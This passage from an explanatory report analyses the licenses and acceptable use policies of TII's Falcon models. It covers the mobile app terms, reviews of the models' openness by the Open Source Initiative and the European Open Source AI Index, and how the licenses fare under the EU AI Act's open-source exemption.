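That would change if TII amended only one policy, for example by adding a ban on military use to the December 2024 policy. Read literally, the Falcon 2 license would make the newest policy on the site the "latest version", so the ban would apply to Falcon 2 users too. The better reading is that each license has its own policy, because the December 2024 policy restricts only the "Relevant Model" and works based on it, as the TII Falcon License defines them. The ban would apply to Falcon 3 users on either reading, even if they had been checking the general address and seen no change there.

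### The mobile app

People who use Falcon through TII's own services may be subject to different terms from those who download it. Al Bayan reports, for example, that Falcon-Emirati will be available through the Falcon Chat platform. TII's November 2025 terms for its Falcon mobile app also cover "associated services", though they do not mention Falcon Chat by name.

TII claims all rights to the app's outputs and lets users use the outputs generated for them, subject to its terms. The model licenses contain no such claim. A copywriter who drafts a slogan with a downloaded copy of Falcon 3 owes TII nothing for it and only has to follow the acceptable use policy. If the copywriter uses the app instead, TII owns any rights in the slogan, as far as the contract can achieve that. The copywriter may still use the slogan but would struggle to promise a client exclusive ownership.

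App users may not resell or commercially exploit the app, or use it to train competing services. The December 2024 license, by contrast, permits paid products and does not forbid training a rival model on Falcon's outputs. App users keep whatever rights they have in their prompts, but TII may use the prompts to improve its models, subject to the users' privacy settings and the law. Someone who runs the model on their own machine does not have to send TII any prompts.

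TII can also enforce the app terms much more easily than the model licenses, because it can suspend an account without notice. Users must try to settle a dispute informally before taking it to the UAE courts.

The two sets of terms overlap, however, because the app terms incorporate TII's other Falcon terms, including the page with the four model licenses. The app terms contain no rule about which terms prevail in a conflict. For example, one model license allows commercial use of Falcon, while the app terms forbid commercial exploitation of the app. These can be reconciled if the model license governs copies of the weights and the app terms govern the service.

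If a developer runs Falcon-H1 on a company server and also has the app on a phone, the app terms probably do not make UAE law govern the server. Their opening sentence limits them to the app and its associated services, and the developer did not need the app to obtain the weights. TII could still argue otherwise by citing the final provisions, which describe the combined terms as the entire agreement on the app and "the use of the Falcon LLM".

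## How outside reviewers judged the licenses' openness

TII's press release *Falcon 3* (2024) presents the family as the latest in an "open-source" series, released under a "permissive Apache 2.0-based software license". Capacity Media's *Falcon 3*, a trade-press report, repeated both terms. The Open Source Initiative and the European Open Source AI Index each checked a Falcon model against written criteria, and both found fault with the license.

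"Permissive" is easier to defend as a description of the licenses than "open source." Permissive software licenses usually let people sell modified versions under their own terms, and TII allows this. TII also knew that a definition of open-source AI existed, since *TII to Host Inaugural Open-Source AI Summit* linked the growing global discussion of open-source AI to the Open Source Initiative's new definition.

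### The Open Source AI Definition

The Open Source Initiative published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition on 28 October 2024. It had written its older Open Source Definition for programs, which people change by editing source code. Nobody edits billions of model weights by hand, so the initiative had to decide what someone needs in order to change an AI system.

Under the Open Source Initiative's definition, anyone must be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, and to study, modify and share it. The developer must also supply:

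- **Data information:** a description of all the training data, detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, with lists of the data that others can download or buy.
- **Code:** the complete source code for processing the data and for training and running the system.
- **Parameters:** the weights, on terms that the initiative approves.

Developers may withhold data they cannot legally share, such as medical records, but they must still describe it. The same requirements apply to anyone who publishes only weights and calls them open source.

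TII's acceptable use policy conflicts with the freedom to use a system for any purpose, which the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI requires. The definition makes no exception for safety. The initiative explains in its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* that developers remain free to follow responsible practices, and it treats rules on how people use AI as a separate matter, partly for governments to decide.

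### The 2024 review of Falcon

Before settling the text, the initiative asked volunteers to test drafts on 13 systems whose developers called them open. Casey Valk of the software company Nutanix and Jean-Pierre Lorre of the French company LINAGORA reviewed Falcon. Reviewers worked in a public spreadsheet, where they looked for the legal document covering each required component and judged whether the document let people use, study, modify and share that component.

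Many reviewers got stuck searching for information about the systems. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Initial Report on Definition Validation*, developers took no part in reviewing the seven newly added systems, which included Falcon, and most of the review spreadsheets had many blanks. One reviewer noted that a system's source code might be spread over several repositories and its documentation over several reports or blog posts. The Open Source Initiative acknowledges in its final report that most volunteers could not complete their reviews or reach a conclusion.

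The same report nevertheless puts Falcon in a group of three systems that "would pass if they changed their license". The other two are BLOOM and StarCoder2, whose licenses also restrict use, so the Open Source Initiative was probably objecting to TII's acceptable use policy. Four entries passed outright, including Pythia from the research group EleutherAI. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because they lacked required components. In its FAQ, the initiative writes more cautiously that Falcon "would probably pass" and that none of the results are certifications.

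The report does not specify which Falcon model the volunteers reviewed. The Open Source Initiative's call for volunteers, from early May 2024, lists only "Falcon". Falcon 7B and 40B are unlikely because they were already under Apache 2.0. Falcon 180B is more likely than Falcon 2 11B, the other remaining candidate, because TII released Falcon 2 about a week after the call. If the volunteers did review Falcon 180B, its license had a hosting ban that TII has since dropped and use restrictions that remain in TII's later licenses.

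The conclusion that only the license kept Falcon from passing has less support than the objection to the license itself. To reach it, reviewers had to find the training code and the data information, but the report gives no breakdown for Falcon. The organizers were strict about this with Mixtral, which they moved to the failing group after learning that its developer, Mistral, had not released its data preparation code under an approved license.

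### The European Open Source AI Index

A September 2025 version of the OSAI Index has an entry for Falcon-H1-34B-Instruct. The index covers 14 aspects of each model, from weights to documentation.

TII does well on several of the index's criteria. It published the weights of both the base model and the instruction-tuned version, a comprehensive model card, and a technical paper that describes the hardware and the instruction-tuning data. The index found only a small sample of the base model's training data. It found no datasheet (a structured description of a dataset) and no training code, and therefore no documentation of the code. It rates the license "not an open license".

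The license criterion requires that licenses approved by the Open Source Initiative cover the whole project, including the data sources and the training code. TII would fail it even with a less restrictive acceptable use policy.

Some of the evidence in the Falcon-H1 entry is about earlier Falcon models. For the base data, the index quotes a blog post about the first Falcon generation, which TII trained mostly on its RefinedWeb collection of web pages. For the license, it links to a page for Falcon 3. The license rating is probably still right, because Falcon-H1 appears to use the same December 2024 text. The finding on data is less certain, since TII may have trained Falcon-H1 on a different mixture.

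### Whether a new license would be enough

If TII put Falcon-H1 under Apache 2.0, anyone could use the weights for any purpose. But the model would still not meet the Open Source AI Definition unless TII also released the complete training code and enough information about the data. The 2024 review's conclusion that a license change would probably be enough therefore does not apply to Falcon-H1.

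The wording of the December 2024 license supports this judgment. TII defines "Source" form as "the preferred form for making modifications" and includes training datasets in it. A trained model is "Object" form, like a compiled program. Each Relevant Model is at first available "in Object form only", so by TII's definitions, people who download Falcon 3 do not receive the preferred form for modifying it. The wording covers only the first release, so TII could release the Source form later.

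TII's definition of "Source" is broader on data than the Open Source Initiative's requirement. NVIDIA's *tiiuae / falcon3-7b-instruct* lists the model's training dataset as "Not publicly available". The model could still meet the Open Source AI Definition if TII had good reason to withhold the data and described it fully.

How much the missing parts matter depends on the user. A company that wants Falcon to answer questions about its products can fine-tune the weights without seeing the original training data. A university that wants to know how the model would behave if TII had left out certain websites has to retrain it, which requires the code and a detailed account of the data.

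### The complaint on the Open Source Initiative's forum

A thread on the Open Source Initiative's forum titled "Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi pretending to have 'Open Source'" had drawn three replies by 22 January 2025. The complaint quotes the wrong license for the Falcon models of that time.

The quoted text is TII's royalty license of May 2023. TII replaced it with Apache 2.0 for Falcon 40B within the month, and it never covered later models. After the change, jdpressman asked TII on Hugging Face, in *Ambiguous License*, why a model labeled Apache 2.0 still came with the original Falcon license. TII replied that Apache 2.0 applied and promised to remove what was left of the old license that day. The person who made the forum complaint may have seen a similar leftover copy.

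The accusation is sounder than the evidence given for it. When the thread was last active, Falcon 3 was a month old, and TII was calling it open source while restricting what people could do with it.

### The dispute over use restrictions

TII is one of many developers that restrict how people use their models. *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0*, a post on Wolters Kluwer's legal blog, places such restrictions in the tradition of Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL). RAIL advocates want to prevent misuse of models, and the licenses typically exclude unlawful uses such as discrimination or defamation.

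The argument for use restrictions is that a developer cannot recall published weights, so the license is its main remaining connection to the people who use them. A flow-down clause extends the restrictions to people the developer has never dealt with. The terms may also give a developer some legal basis to act against a particular misuse in countries that have no law on it. They can also make release possible if the developer's lawyers would otherwise have kept the weights private.

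Critics argue that the restrictions mostly burden people who would not have caused harm anyway. A drug company planning a lawful trial on mice may choose a model under Apache 2.0 to avoid TII's vague ban on harming "living beings", even if TII would never object. TII's right to change the policy also deters such users.

Both arguments have merit, but the critics' argument is stronger against TII's policy than against use restrictions in general. A developer can list a few serious harms, define them, and promise not to change the list for a released model. Such a license would still not meet the Open Source AI Definition, but it would deter far fewer lawful users. TII would lose little by adopting it, since TII's current wording is hard to enforce.

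Wolters Kluwer considers RAIL terms incompatible with the Open Source AI Definition, regardless of their aims. It suggests grading models by how open each part is, because only some projects may pass an all-or-nothing test. On such a scale, Falcon would rank above a model available only through a paid service and below one released with its code and data.

### The AI Act exemption

The term "open source" also has legal consequences in the European Union, where the AI Act exempts providers of general-purpose AI models from some duties if the models are under a free and open-source license. A participant in the Open Source Initiative's validation thread predicted that some large developers would keep calling their systems open source partly to escape these duties.

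The exemption is fairly narrow. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it frees a provider from three duties: keeping technical documentation for the authorities, giving documentation to companies that build the model into their products, and, if the provider is based outside the EU, appointing a representative there. The last would matter to TII, which is based in Abu Dhabi. Every provider must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. The most capable models, those with "systemic risk", get no exemption.

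The exemption probably matters for Falcon 3. The Commission generally treats a language model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations, and presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵. TII reports training Falcon 3 on 14 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At the common estimate of six operations per parameter per token, a model with 7 billion parameters trained on all the data would take 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (14 × 10¹²), or about 6 × 10²³ operations, which is between the two thresholds.

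The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) require that a qualifying license let users freely access, use, modify and redistribute the model. Terms that disqualify a license include a ban on commercial use and a requirement to obtain a separate commercial license for specific uses. The Falcon 180B license would probably fail on the second ground because of its hosting clause, while the December 2024 license comes closer to qualifying.

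| The Commission's condition | December 2024 license | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Free access to the model | Anyone can download the weights without paying | Met |
| No charge for use | Royalty-free for everyone | Met |
| Freedom to modify | Allowed | Met |
| Freedom to redistribute, even under closed terms | Allowed, with a credit line and the use restrictions attached | Met if the restrictions are acceptable |
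| No separate license for specific uses | None needed | Met |
| Use for any purpose, apart from reasonable safety limits | Four prohibitions, which TII may change | Doubtful |

The outcome depends on the last row. The Commission generally requires a license to permit any use, but it accepts "specific, safety-oriented terms" for applications or domains where use would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. These terms must be proportionate and based on objective criteria. The law firm Orrick highlights this exception in *The EU AI Act*. The exception makes the Commission's test more lenient than the Open Source Initiative's, which allows no such limits.

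TII's ban on exploiting or harming minors fits the Commission's concession well. The ban on illegal use is broader than the Commission's wording because it covers trivial offenses, but it forbids only what is already illegal. The ban on harmful falsehoods is arguable. The ban on disparaging others addresses no obvious significant risk and could itself discourage legitimate criticism. The protection of all "living beings" would be too broad to be proportionate if a court took it literally.

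TII's power to update the policy is a more basic problem. The Commission takes freedom of use to mean a guarantee that the provider will not use its intellectual property rights to restrict use of the model. TII does not give this guarantee, because it can add a prohibition at any time. TII could reply that the current policy is mild and that a regulator should judge a new prohibition only if TII adds one. As written, the license probably fails the test, though a lenient regulator might accept it. TII could make the license much more likely to pass by deleting a few words and keeping the policy unchanged for each release.

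Switching to Apache 2.0 would meet the license requirement for the AI Act's open-source exemption. Beyond the license, the Commission requires only public weights and information on the model's architecture and use, not training code or datasets. A Falcon model could therefore count as open source under the AI Act without meeting the Open Source AI Definition.

Neither the Commission nor a court is known to have ruled on TII's license. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, but they are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. Enforcement is recent, and Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to model providers to 24 August 2026. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that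 the first major test concerns incidents at AI laboratories rather than licenses.

Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models into compliance if they placed them on the EU market before 2 August 2025. This would give TII extra time for Falcon 3 and the first Falcon-H1 models. General-purpose models that TII first released in 2026 do not get this extra time.

### The K2 Horizon models

Another Abu Dhabi institute, the Institute of Foundation Models (IFM), releases much more of the material behind its models than TII does. On 3 September 2026 it published six models called K2 Horizon. According to Reuters' *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (2026), the release includes weights, training data, code, methods and intermediate checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). Outside researchers can use these to retrace the training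 and try to reproduce the results. The largest model has 375 billion parameters, about twice as many as Falcon 180B, and the smallest is meant for devices such as smartwatches.

IFM's founder, Eric Xing, told Reuters that he wanted to set a reference point for "a truly open model release". The K2 Horizon materials are the ones that the OSAI Index could not find, or found only in part, for Falcon-H1. Reuters does not name K2 Horizon's license. An acceptable use policy like TII's would keep the model outside the Open Source AI Definition too, regardless of how much data and code came with it.
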